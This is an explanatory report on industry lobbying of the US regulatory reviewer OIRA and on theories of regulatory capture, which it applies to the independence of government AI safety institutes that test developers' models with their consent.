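# Industry Access to Regulatory Reviewers and What It Implies for AI Safety Institutes

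## Regulatory reviewers, AI safety institutes and what capture means

In centralized regulatory review, one office close to the head of government examines agencies' draft rules before the agencies issue them. In the United States, that office is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in the Executive Office of the President. While OIRA is reviewing a rule, companies, trade associations, unions and campaign groups can ask to meet its officials and argue for changes. OIRA must log these meetings, and researchers have used the logs to study who gets meetings and whether rules change afterward. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, raise a similar question because they work closely with the companies whose models they test.

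### One rule from draft to publication

Congress often writes statutes in broad terms and leaves agencies to fill in the detail with rules, which bind people much as statutes do. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015), a study of lobbying at OMB, cites one scholar's estimate that agencies, not the legislature, produce 90% of US "laws".

Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants to cap the amount of some metal that power plants may release into rivers. Its staff draft a proposed rule. Whether OIRA reviews the draft depends on whether the rule is "significant", a term that President Clinton defined in 1993 in the White House's *Executive Order #12866*, which still governs the process. A rule is significant if it may do any one of these things:

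1. Have an effect on the economy of $100 million or more in a year, or do material harm to the economy or some part of it (jobs, competition and productivity included), to people's health or safety, to the environment, or to state, local or tribal governments and communities.
2. Create a serious inconsistency with what another agency is doing or planning.
3. Make a material difference to what benefit programs, grants, loans or user fees cost or bring in for the government, or to what their recipients can claim and must do.
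4. Raise novel legal or policy issues that arise from legal mandates, the president's priorities or the principles in the order.

President Biden raised the dollar figure to $200 million in 2023, and OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings* used the higher number. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which put the test back at $100 million. The dollar test accounts for a minority of the rules OIRA reviews. About 82% of the rules in Haeder and Yackee's data, which OMB reviewed between 2005 and 2011, were not "economically significant". The fourth ground is broad enough to cover almost anything the White House cares about.

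The EPA first sends OIRA a list of planned rules and marks the ones it considers significant. OIRA then has ten working days to select others for review, and it can also waive review of a rule on the list.

If the river rule is significant, the EPA sends OIRA the text, an explanation of why the country needs the rule, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. If the rule meets the first ground, the EPA must also send the underlying analysis and explain why it prefers its plan to the alternatives. OIRA checks the package against the law, the president's priorities and other agencies' plans. The EPA then publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and invites public comment. Under the order, the comment period should usually last at least 60 days.

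The EPA has to consider the comments, and it usually revises the rule. It then sends the revised text, called the *draft final rule*, to OIRA for a second review. After that review, the EPA publishes the final rule, and power plants have to obey it. The draft final rule is valuable to researchers because the agency submits it after the public comment period is over, so differences between it and the published rule arose during OIRA's review.

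### What OIRA can do without a veto

OIRA has 90 calendar days for each review, or 45 if it has already reviewed the same material and nothing important has changed. It has ten working days for steps that come before a proposal, such as a notice of inquiry. The director of OMB can extend a review once, by up to 30 days. The agency head can also request an extension, which the order does not limit.

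Under the order, the EPA formally keeps the decision-making authority Congress gave it, and OIRA cannot rewrite the river rule. But the EPA may not publish the rule until OIRA finishes or waives its review, or the time for review runs out. OIRA can clear a rule with or without changes or return it with a written explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* (2011) adds that OIRA can also encourage the agency to withdraw it. If OIRA and the agency cannot agree, the dispute goes to the president, or to the vice president at the president's request. Only the OMB director or an agency head can send it there, not a company or campaign group.

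Haeder and Yackee follow earlier scholars in holding that OMB can stall a rule indefinitely and that agencies normally make the changes it suggests, even though an agency could on paper wait out the 90 days. The limit is compatible with indefinite delay because an agency head works for the president, and so has good reason to "request" an extension that the White House wants. OMB also reviews the agency's budget, and OIRA reads some drafts informally before the agency submits them and the 90 days begin.

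The General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, reviewed 85 rules in 2003 and found that OIRA had significantly affected more than a third of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's account of the study, OIRA most often changed the explanatory language in the preamble. So a change by OIRA can be anything from a reworded explanation to a weaker limit on a metal.

### From Reagan's order to the independent agencies

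Presidents reviewed agency rules before OIRA existed. In 1971 President Nixon had agencies send OMB their significant draft rules on the environment, consumer protection, and health and safety, and OMB circulated them to other agencies for comment. President Carter's reviewers filed their views on the public record during the public comment period.

Congress created OIRA in 1980 mainly to control federal paperwork. In February 1981 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, and his administration soon had OIRA review the substance of rules as well. Agencies now had to show, where the law allowed, that a rule's benefits to society outweighed its costs, and they had to send drafts to OMB before anyone outside government saw them. The order did not require anyone to disclose OIRA's comments. OIRA reviewed nearly 2,800 rules that year. Its staff had started at 77, and about half of them worked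 on paperwork requests. Critics complained that business groups were holding influential off-the-record meetings with OMB officials.

Clinton's Executive Order 12866 replaced Reagan's order in 1993. It kept review before publication but limited it to significant rules, set deadlines and made contacts with outsiders public. The number of reviews fell to between 500 and 700 a year. Later presidents of both parties kept this framework, but the Congressional Research Service describes OIRA as a "counselor" to agencies under Clinton and a "gatekeeper" again under George W. Bush.

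Reagan and Clinton had both exempted the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress partly insulated from presidential control, from OIRA review. President Trump ended that exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025). Independent agencies must now also send OIRA their significant proposed and final rules. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision and regulation of banks. A bank or telecommunications company unhappy with a commission's draft can now also meet with OIRA.

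### What a 12866 meeting is

A 12866 meeting is a meeting that an outside party requests with OIRA about a rule under review. OIRA explained the practice in December 2023 in its *Guidance Implementing Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14094 (Modernizing Regulatory Review)*. Any individual or organization may ask for a meeting, and OIRA tries to grant every request, whatever the requester's size or opinion, but industry holds most of the meetings. OIRA staff do not look for people to hear from, so a group that wants a meeting has to know that the rule has arrived at OIRA. OIRA concedes in the guidance that this can be difficult without checking its website frequently.

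Only the OIRA administrator or a designee may hear an outsider's oral case about a rule under review. OIRA must also invite the agency that wrote the rule, though the agency does not always attend. The requester can bring others, and a law firm may make the request on a client's behalf. Officials mostly listen, and they can ask clarifying questions but do not reveal the government's internal thinking. At the time of the guidance, OIRA held all the meetings by telephone or online, generally with audio only. It reported that most rules drew fewer than five requests and that more than 50 was rare.

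A meeting with OIRA doesn't replace a written comment to the agency. If a utility tells OIRA about a flaw in the river rule but never files a comment, the EPA does not have to treat the point as part of the public comment record.

When OIRA finishes its review it cancels any meeting still on the calendar, so a shorter review leaves less time to get a meeting. In October 2025 OIRA cut the presumptive maximum review to 14 days for deregulatory actions on rules that are unlawful on their face, and to 28 days for other deregulatory actions that rest on a factual record, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA memo on agency deregulation implications for health care*. Someone who opposes such a repeal has two to four weeks to notice it, ask for a meeting and get one.

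### What an AI safety institute does

Unlike OIRA, which examines a text, an AI safety institute examines a product. Its central task is evaluation, in which staff give an advanced AI model a range of tasks and observe what it can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. The institutes also did research, worked on standards and cooperated with other governments.

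None of the three had regulatory powers. Such an institute cannot fine a developer, order it to hand over a model or block a release. It tests unreleased models with the developers' agreement. The European Union's AI Office does some of the same testing, but it also enforces a law. Araujo and colleagues note that the institutes' relationship with industry has been productively close, and that some analysts worry about the effect on their impartiality.

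The British institute grew out of a task force the government announced in April 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both names abbreviate to UK AISI.

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month of 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump officially renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", as reported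 in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

NIST's official page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center roles that are in tension. The center is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with developers. It is also to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. The same small staff therefore examine the companies and look after some of their interests, though this doesn't make their test results wrong.

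### Capture, and what falls short of it

People who worry about arrangements like these often reach for the word "capture". Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), use it for something fairly specific. In their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They thought that scholars diagnosed it too easily, often by finding a decision that an industry liked and working backward. To prove capture, on their standard, a researcher has to supply

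1. an account of what the public interest requires, specific enough that evidence could show it to be mistaken;
2. a shift in policy away from that and toward what the industry wants; and
3. action by the industry in deliberate pursuit of the shift, effective enough that it plausibly caused a good part of it.

In the river rule example, utilities meet OIRA, and the final cap on the metal is looser than the one in the draft. This doesn't satisfy any of the three conditions by itself, though it looks bad. The original cap might have cost a great deal and protected almost nobody, in which case the looser one serves the public better, even if it also pleases the utilities. Or the White House might have wanted a looser cap all along and would have insisted on it without any meeting. One rule is also not enough to show a pattern.

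Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry pressure makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. It therefore makes sense to repair a weakly captured agency and perhaps to abolish a strongly captured one.

This demanding standard has drawbacks. People disagree about what the public interest is, so an inquiry can stall at the first condition. The third condition excludes cases where officials gradually come to share companies' outlook without anyone having planned it, which may be just as harmful. But under a looser standard, every industry victory would count as capture, including deserved ones.

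Most of the evidence about reviewers and evaluators concerns something less than capture, and it helps to have separate words for it.

*Access* is the chance to make a case to the officials who decide or advise. An entry in a meeting log is enough to prove access.

*Influence* means that the decision would have been different without the contact. Comparing two drafts shows that a rule changed, but to show influence, a researcher must also estimate what would have happened otherwise. Influence can be healthy. For example, a utility's engineer may point out that no instrument can measure the metal at the proposed level, or an AI developer may show an institute that a faulty setup made a model look weaker than it is.

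*Improper influence* works through something that should not affect the decision, such as a promised job, a concealed contact or a threat to cut off an evaluator who publishes bad news. Showing it requires evidence of the means used, because a changed outcome reveals little about them. In the 2023 guidance, OIRA wrote of reducing "disparate and undue influence", a phrase that conflates two complaints. One is that some groups are heard more than others. The other is that officials give some arguments or people more weight than they deserve.

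*Capture* is influence that persists and harms the public, and it need not involve anything improper. An industry could in principle capture a reviewer through lawful, logged meetings, by sending well-prepared lawyers to every one for twenty years while nobody represented the other side. An industry can also influence an agency without access. The agency may write a weaker draft because it expects the industry to object, and no log will record that effect.

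### Why compare reviewers with AI evaluators

Both OIRA and an AI safety institute check something before it reaches the public, without the power to rewrite it, and both hear from companies with a lot of money at stake. The American institute may also be moving closer to OIRA within the government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration planned in October 2026 to transfer three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. The comparison is useful because researchers can study three decades of OIRA's meeting logs and compare drafts with the published rules, while AI testing is only a few years old and much of it happens under private agreements. But an institute can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access, whereas an OIRA official could read an agency's draft without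 ever meeting a lobbyist. So even a firm finding that meetings change little at OIRA would not show that industry has little influence on AI evaluators.

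## How access could change a decision: theory and expert judgment

A utility that meets OIRA about the river rule has access. If the meeting changes the cap on the metal, something must have passed between the utility and the officials, perhaps a favor, a warning about political trouble, a fact, a way of seeing the problem or the prospect of a job. Scholars have developed a theory for each, and the theories imply different evidence in the records.

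### Favors

The best-known theory comes from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as a product that industries buy. Only the state may lawfully coerce people, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product or fix prices. In return, it gives the governing party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, fundraising and jobs for party workers. Consumers rarely offer politicians more than the industry does, because each of them loses too little to bother learning about the issue. Stigler put the cost of US oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year and thought that informed voters would have rejected them. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

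He tried the idea out on trucks. In the early 1930s every state limited their weight. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, while railroads feared them as rivals on short routes. Stigler fitted this equation to the 48 states:

*weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of a rail haul) + d × (share of roads with a good surface)*

States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried goods too far for trucks to compete, and where the roads were better. These three variables accounted for about half the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheel trucks.

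But Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* offers a rival explanation for the railroad result, which it takes from Daniel Carpenter. Thinly populated states have long rail hauls but also fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so legislators who cared only about the public could have produced the same pattern. The same difficulty applies to any finding that rules tend to match what OIRA's visitors wanted.

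Carrigan and Coglianese also fault Stigler for barely distinguishing legislators from bureaucrats. That matters at OIRA, where most of the staff are civil servants with no campaigns to fund, so a political favor has to influence them through the president. In Haeder and Yackee's account, presidents don't like to be seen siding with organized interests, and OMB review lets them grant a concession that few people notice. In return, the group supports the president's agenda, or at least doesn't attack it. The bargain is unwritten, but both sides have a reason to keep it if they expect to deal with each other again. If this is right, changes should go disproportionately to groups with a lot to give, such as big campaign donors, and should be more common on obscure rules than on well-known ones.

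The economist Sam Peltzman describes a similar case in the essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022). In 1970–71 he was on the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on a committee that was considering more competition in rail and truck freight. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against it. The railroads and the companies that shipped goods stood to gain but did not actively lobby for it. Then Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, told a White House meeting that members of Congress were frightened of the truckers, and the plan died. In 1975, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within five years Congress had enacted every item on the committee's list. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation and railroad bankruptcies, which had made the old system too expensive. Because the truckers'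 lobbying was decisive in 1971 but had almost no effect a few years later, a theory that considers only who lobbied is incomplete.

### Signals

In Haeder and Yackee's main argument, lobbying can change a rule by giving OMB information, even if OMB does no one a favor. OMB's reviewers are generalists who may not know how an industry will react to a rule. Lobbying takes time and money, so a group that turns up shows that it cares. If everyone who turns up objects to the same provision, OMB learns that keeping it could cause the president trouble and that dropping it will anger nobody who is paying attention, so it asks the agency for a change. If rival groups turn up, any change will alienate one side and the lobbying is harder to interpret, so OMB is more likely to leave the text alone. Ten utilities lobbying alone should therefore change the river rule more than ten utilities opposed by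 five fishing groups.

This prediction does not distinguish signals from favors, because Stigler also expected organized opponents to weaken, delay or prevent what an industry wanted. He noted that states with many livestock relative to their rural population began licensing veterinarians later than other states. Livestock farmers are a well-defined group of customers with a reason to oppose limits on who may treat their animals.

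A better test is whether groups with little to trade get changes when they lobby alone. If meetings work as signals, health campaigners who face no opposition should also get changes. Haeder and Yackee found more change when only business groups lobbied but no such effect for public interest groups. This fits poorly with the idea that OMB responds to all signals alike, and better with the idea that the White House fears complaints from business more. They do describe one success for a group outside business, the union of the Social Security Administration's judges. The union was the main group to lobby on a rule about hearings, and a mandatory scheduling program in the draft became a three-year pilot.

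The signal has probably also weakened since the years they studied, 2005 to 2011. A telephone meeting costs much less than a visit to Washington, so officials should learn less from a request for one about how strongly a group feels.

### Information, outlook and jobs

Visitors also know things that officials don't. A utility, for example, knows what its filters cost and how often they fail. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence on US AI policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to exploit such an advantage. In "information management", a company withholds facts or releases only flattering ones. In "information overload", an idea from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, it sends officials more information than they can assess, so that they scrutinize less.

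If officials depend on industry for facts, industry visitors should have more influence over technical rules than simple ones, and less where a university or government laboratory can check their figures. Changes to the text should also match data or wording the visitors supplied. This pattern would look the same whether the facts were correct or misleading, and visitors often supply both. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired senior officials who used to fight cybercrime. These former officials gave Congress both real expertise and points that suited the company.

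Officials may also lean toward an industry without getting anything from it. James Kwak, whose work on financial regulators Wei and colleagues draw on, called this "cultural capture" and described three ways it can happen. Officials may see people in the industry as part of their own group, know them personally or look up to them. If he is right, officials would find the same argument more convincing when someone they admire makes it, even without new facts or rewards. Meeting logs are poor evidence of this effect because officials may have formed their outlook years before the meeting. An experiment that gave officials the same memo under different authors' names would be more useful.

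Industry can also reward officials through jobs. Stigler guessed that legislative leaders receive much of their compensation outside politics, and that this explains why so many politicians are lawyers. Everyone needs lawyers, so a company can reward a congressman by sending ordinary business to his law firm, while rewarding a doctor would require a bribe. For a regulatory official, the reward would be a later job in the industry. If so, officials who go on to take such jobs should have been easier on the industry than colleagues who handled similar cases and stayed, especially in their last months in government. But employers also pay for knowledge. An expert at a US think tank told Wei and colleagues that industry would eagerly recruit whoever wrote the first AI rules, because of that person's contacts. That person would not need to write weak rules to be hired, and might even profit from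 complicated ones.

### Could a central reviewer correct capture elsewhere?

The discussion so far has treated OIRA as a target of industry influence. Livermore and Revesz (2013) argue in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* that it can be a remedy, because a central reviewer is well placed to correct capture at the agencies. They give four reasons, which they also present to a wider audience in *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, published in The Regulatory Review.

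One reason is that OIRA is a generalist. A utility that constantly deals with the EPA benefits greatly from good relations there. OIRA handles every agency's significant rules, and the utility cares about only a few of them, so it gains less from courting OIRA. This argument seems right for a single industry, but it is weaker for law firms and broad business associations, which have an interest in rules from many agencies. And a utility doesn't need a long relationship if one well-prepared meeting will do. Haeder and Yackee argue that generalists find lobbying useful because they are not specialists, so being a generalist may also make OIRA easier to persuade.

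Livermore and Revesz also point to OIRA's coordination with other agencies. OIRA asks them for their views on a draft, which should dilute the influence of any group that has captured one agency. However, those agencies can also promote the interests of the groups they serve. On Peltzman's committee, every relevant economic interest had an agency representing it and OMB itself favored competition, but the truckers still won.

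Their third reason is cost-benefit analysis, which makes officials count the effects on people who never ask for a meeting. But about 53% of the rules that groups lobbied on in Haeder and Yackee's data did not require a formal analysis. Livermore (2014), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Agency Independence*, argues that standard methods also constrain OIRA's reviewers and so protect agencies' autonomy. If he is right, the methods make it harder for a lobbyist to get a convenient change from OIRA, but also harder for OIRA to repair a captured agency's draft. The methods are also open to dispute. Graham and Noe (2026) consider what analysis of distributional equity should accompany the usual totals.

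Finally, presidents have traditionally chosen OIRA heads who know the regulatory process well and have few ties to particular interest groups. Livermore and Revesz, in The Regulatory Review, think breaking with this practice would hurt a president, but the practice is only a tradition.

Revesz had earlier been more pessimistic. Bagley and Revesz (2006) saw no reason to believe that OMB's place in the White House would protect it from the pathologies of other agencies, and some reason to think it would make them worse. The two positions are compatible because the 2013 article is about what OIRA could do in principle, and it criticizes OIRA for now reviewing what agencies do and almost never what they fail to do. If utilities persuade the EPA not to write a river rule, OIRA has nothing to review. Livermore and Revesz propose that OIRA examine petitions for new rules that agencies have rejected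 or failed to act on.

In *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law*, the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro is less hopeful about political oversight of inaction, calling it a "Maginot Line" for the people whom regulation is supposed to protect. He wants judges to demand fuller explanations from agencies instead. Inaction does not prove capture, though. Wallach, reviewing Carpenter and Moss's book, describes a chapter by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on mine safety, where Congress tends to legislate after accidents that make the news. Critics infer that the mining industry controls its regulator between accidents, but Gordon and Hafer think the agency may instead be responding to changes in the political mood.

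To test the argument directly, a researcher would have to find drafts that already favored an industry, by some independent standard, and see whether OIRA moved them back. Haeder and Yackee's main measure can't show this because it records how much of the text changed, not in whose favor.

### Who needs whom

A utility that wants a looser cap has to ask OIRA for a meeting, whereas an AI safety institute has to ask developers for their models. If a developer refuses, or shares a model too late for proper tests, the institute can't do much.

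Developers do have reasons to agree. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government has probably helped institutes negotiate access, because companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily may face stronger enforcement. But a developer's refusal takes effect immediately, while new enforcement takes years and needs political support.

How well do the predictions about OIRA carry over?

AI safety institutes can exchange favors with industry, as regulators can, but the favors differ. Under Stigler's theory, an institute without coercive power has little to offer an industry. It can still soften its wording, delay publication or leave something untested, and the developer can offer access to its next model. Possible signs of such an exchange are later or narrower access after an unflattering report, or gentler reports when an access agreement is due for renewal. Wei and colleagues did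 not discuss private threats because they considered them less relevant in the United States. But for an institute that depends on voluntary access, a private threat to withdraw it may matter more than any donation.

The signaling argument applies poorly to an institute's tests of AI models. The number of groups that complain about a model does not change what the model can do in a test. An institute also has no contested discussions to compare with uncontested ones, because a developer's rivals and critics aren't normally present when the institute and the developer discuss a test. The argument may still apply to an institute's draft guidelines, on which many groups can comment.

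Of the ways access could change a decision, dependence on information carries over best from OIRA to AI safety institutes. OIRA's generalists mostly weigh other people's figures, whereas the American and British institutes hired well-known AI researchers, including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who can produce their own figures once they have access to a model. But they can't test the parts a developer withholds. If this dependence distorts an institute's work, its reports should be missing results for those parts, even when every published number is correct.

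A shared outlook and the prospect of industry jobs should matter at least as much at AI safety institutes as at OIRA. Araujo and colleagues note that institutes have recruited from industry as well as from universities and civil society. People who have worked on the same problems may agree too readily about which risks deserve a test. In an interview with Wei and colleagues, an executive at a US advocacy group compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, saying that there are few credible experts who have no ties to the industry and would not look for a job there after government. Any effect will be hard to measure, however. The American institute had around a dozen staff in 2024, too few for a meaningful statistical comparison between those who leave for industry and those who stay.

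Livermore and Revesz's reasoning implies that the institutes are vulnerable to industry influence. An institute works on one subject and deals repeatedly with a handful of companies, so each company has much to gain from cultivating it. In this respect it resembles the specialized agencies that OIRA is supposed to correct.

### Keeping testers and regulators apart

Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes should keep to research, standards and cooperation and leave regulation to other agencies, which would help the institutes work with companies. A developer can presumably speak more freely to testers who cannot fine it. Staying out of regulation also lets a small technical body avoid the procedures and political fights that come with legal powers.

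There is little evidence that lacking regulatory powers helps an institute get access. The British and American institutes got access to leading companies' models before release, but none of the first three institutes could regulate, so there is no institute with regulatory powers to compare them with. The two may have got access despite lacking those powers. Araujo and colleagues argue that companies cooperate because they fear enforcement, which suggests that regulatory powers would help. An institute without such powers can still benefit from that fear if there is a regulator elsewhere in government. Otherwise, it can rely only on the possibility that politicians will create one, and the study reports a concern that voluntary testing makes them less willing to do so.

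Araujo and colleagues also acknowledge a case for combining the two jobs. Regulators who work alongside technical experts may write sounder rules, and outside experts may find it easier to take part. The EU's AI Office both tests and enforces. If developers give it worse access to the same models than they give the British institute, that would support keeping the jobs separate.

Separating the institute from the regulator does little to protect the test results. If the regulator relies on the institute's findings, a developer that can shape those findings can shape the regulation, so it still has a reason to influence the institute. Separation is therefore easier to defend as a way of getting models to test than as a safeguard against capture, and easier still where another body can compel access if developers stop cooperating.

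### What experts expect

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about capture in US policy on general-purpose AI. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. Five were with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation, and four with people at think tanks in the EU and Britain. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

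The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which were most relevant to AI policy at the time.

| Channel | Meaning | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, panels and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power or posts | 10 |
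| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsorship, events or personal ties | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar benefits | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending more than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Deliberately delaying official work, such as standards | 1 |

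As examples of agenda-setting, experts described companies telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, and companies publishing their own safety policies, which then serve as the template for later rules. The former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

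Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, which is the danger in Stigler's classic account. This fits Peltzman's observation in Lancieri and colleagues' collection that industries have often, perhaps mainly, resisted new regulation and gained influence after it arrived. Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured.

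These numbers count interviews, so 15 for agenda-setting and nine for information management does not mean that agenda-setting happens more often or works better when companies try it. A channel as broad as agenda-setting is easy to recognize on a list, and public campaigns are easier to see than a promised job. The team found its interviewees through searches, lists of experts and referrals, and some of the experts may have drawn on the same news stories. None of them could have seen companies influence the enforcement of rules on general-purpose AI, because the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any.

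Lobbying disclosures are firmer evidence of what companies attempt. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023. That supports the experts who named advocacy, but it doesn't show how often the lobbyists got what they wanted. Even a record of their successes wouldn't settle whether the public lost, because the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

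## Who meets with reviewers: studies of meeting logs

OIRA's meeting log records lobbying in more detail than a list of registered lobbyists does. For each 12866 meeting, OIRA publishes the date, the rule, the attendees' names and any documents the visitors provided. Researchers have sorted the visitors by type to see which interests officials heard from, and have matched meetings with review outcomes to see whether OIRA is more likely to change rules that draw visitors.

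Findings about who meets with reviewers depend a good deal on what the researcher counts. Suppose three utilities each send four people to a joint meeting on the river rule, and a fishing group sends one person to a separate one. Industry has half the meetings but 12 of the 13 visitors, or 92%. A researcher who counts rules would record one rule on which OIRA heard both sides.

### What the counts found

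Steven Croley, a legal scholar, published an early study of the log in 2003, with data mostly from the 1990s. By Haeder and Yackee's account, he used cross-tabulations and correlations and found that most of the rules that groups lobbied on changed during review, but he did not conclude that lobbying caused the changes. He also found that groups lobbied on only a small share of rules, and took this as a sign that they expected little from lobbying. Haeder and Yackee found a similar share in their own data, 126 of 1,526 final rules (8.3%), but they think it equally possible that groups save their effort for rules where they expect to succeed.

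Steven Balla, Jennifer Deets and Forrest Maltzman did a similar study in 2011 and found little evidence that lobbying OMB changes rules "as a general matter."

The best-known count came out the same year. Rena Steinzor, Michael Patoka and James Goodwin wrote it for the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favors stronger regulation, which announced the results in *Behind Closed Doors at the White House*. They covered meetings from October 16, 2001, when OIRA began posting meeting notices online, to June 1, 2011, and counted appearances, so a lobbyist who attended ten meetings counts ten times. Of 5,759 appearances by outsiders, 65% were by people representing industry and 12% by people from public interest groups. *OIRA's All-You-Can-Meet Policy in Practice* (Somberg, 2011) gives the numbers as 3,763 and 708. Industry's lead was smaller under President Obama than under President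 George W. Bush, but OIRA recorded changes to more rules under Obama.

| | Bush (from October 2001) | Obama (to June 2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors from industry | 68% | 62% |
| Visitors from public interest groups | 10% | 16% |
| Meetings before the proposal was public | 39% | 47% |
| Reviewed rules that OIRA recorded as changed | 64% | 76% |

Outside groups lobbied on about 8% of the OIRA reviews in the study, and those reviews drew about two meetings each on average. The Center's announcement reports 1,080 meetings and says outside parties lobbied on 501 completed reviews. In The Regulatory Review's *Centralized Review Politicizes Protection of Public Health, Worker Safety, and the Environment*, Steinzor wrote that OIRA conducted 6,194 reviews and that 1,080 of them involved meetings, which would be 17%. The announcement has to be right, because 1,080 reviews with meetings would be more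 than double the 501. The 8% also fits the findings of Croley and of Haeder and Yackee.

The imbalance looks worse when counted by review than by visitor. OIRA met only with industry in 73% of the reviews that had meetings, and heard from a range of interests in just 16%. These figures are more useful than the 65% figure for visitors if the concern is one-sided information, because an official who hears five industry lobbyists and one critic has at least heard the critic.

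Steinzor and her coauthors were especially troubled that 43% of the meetings took place before the public had seen the proposal. They argued that lobbyists and OIRA's economists had already reshaped the text by the time the public could comment. OIRA at the time even met with people about rules that agencies had not yet submitted. The 43% figure isn't surprising in itself, because OIRA normally reviews a rule twice, and roughly half the meetings would come early if visitors had no preference between the two reviews. The better reason for concern is that a group can hardly argue against a change to a draft it hasn't seen, which would be true even if the figure were 10%.

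*Out of the public's eye?* (Haeder and Yackee 2020) describes who attended meetings between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups held nearly 800 meetings on 315 rules, according to Haeder and Yackee's summary in The Regulatory Review, *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking*. The Education Department's "gainful employment" rule, which set standards for career-training programs, drew the most, with 17 meetings and 43 groups. Industry groups, together with law and lobbying firms, made up almost two-thirds of attendance.

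That is close to the Center's 65% but does not independently confirm it, because the two periods overlap by more than six years and Haeder and Yackee, in their 2015 article, took their categories of "industry" and "public interest" groups from the Center's database. How to classify law firms is also a judgment call. Haeder and Yackee note that law firms often work with industry groups, but they can also represent a city or a charity.

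### How a comma becomes a change

Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* lists the outcomes OIRA can record when it finishes a review: "consistent without change", "consistent with change", returned to the agency, withdrawn by the agency, and some administrative categories. The Congressional Research Service found that most rules fall under one of the first two, so for most rules the official record of the review shows only whether the rule changed.

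Haeder and Yackee, citing the rulemaking specialist Curtis Copeland, point out that OIRA's measure of whether a rule changed ignores the size and content of the change, so even a trivial punctuation change counts. Sunstein (2013), who ran OIRA under Obama, likewise wrote that the changes may be "minor, perhaps even cosmetic". The river rule would be "consistent with change" whether OIRA persuaded the EPA to double the amount of metal that power plants may release or someone only deleted a comma from the preamble.

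The code can also miss successful lobbying. Suppose OIRA's staff are about to ask for a tighter cap, but the utilities talk them out of it. The rule goes through "without change", and a researcher using the code would list the meeting as having made no difference.

This matters for the Center's most quoted result, that rules with meetings were 29% more likely to change than rules without them. The announcement calls this a correlation. Steinzor's essay says that meetings "make it" more likely that OIRA will change a rule, but the correlation can't establish that meetings cause the changes.

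Most reviewed rules changed, whether or not anyone met with reviewers about them. EPA rules made up 11% of reviews and changed 84% of the time, while other agencies' rules changed 65% of the time, so about 67% of all reviewed rules changed. If rules with meetings were 29% more likely to change, then roughly 85% of them changed, compared with 66% of the rest.

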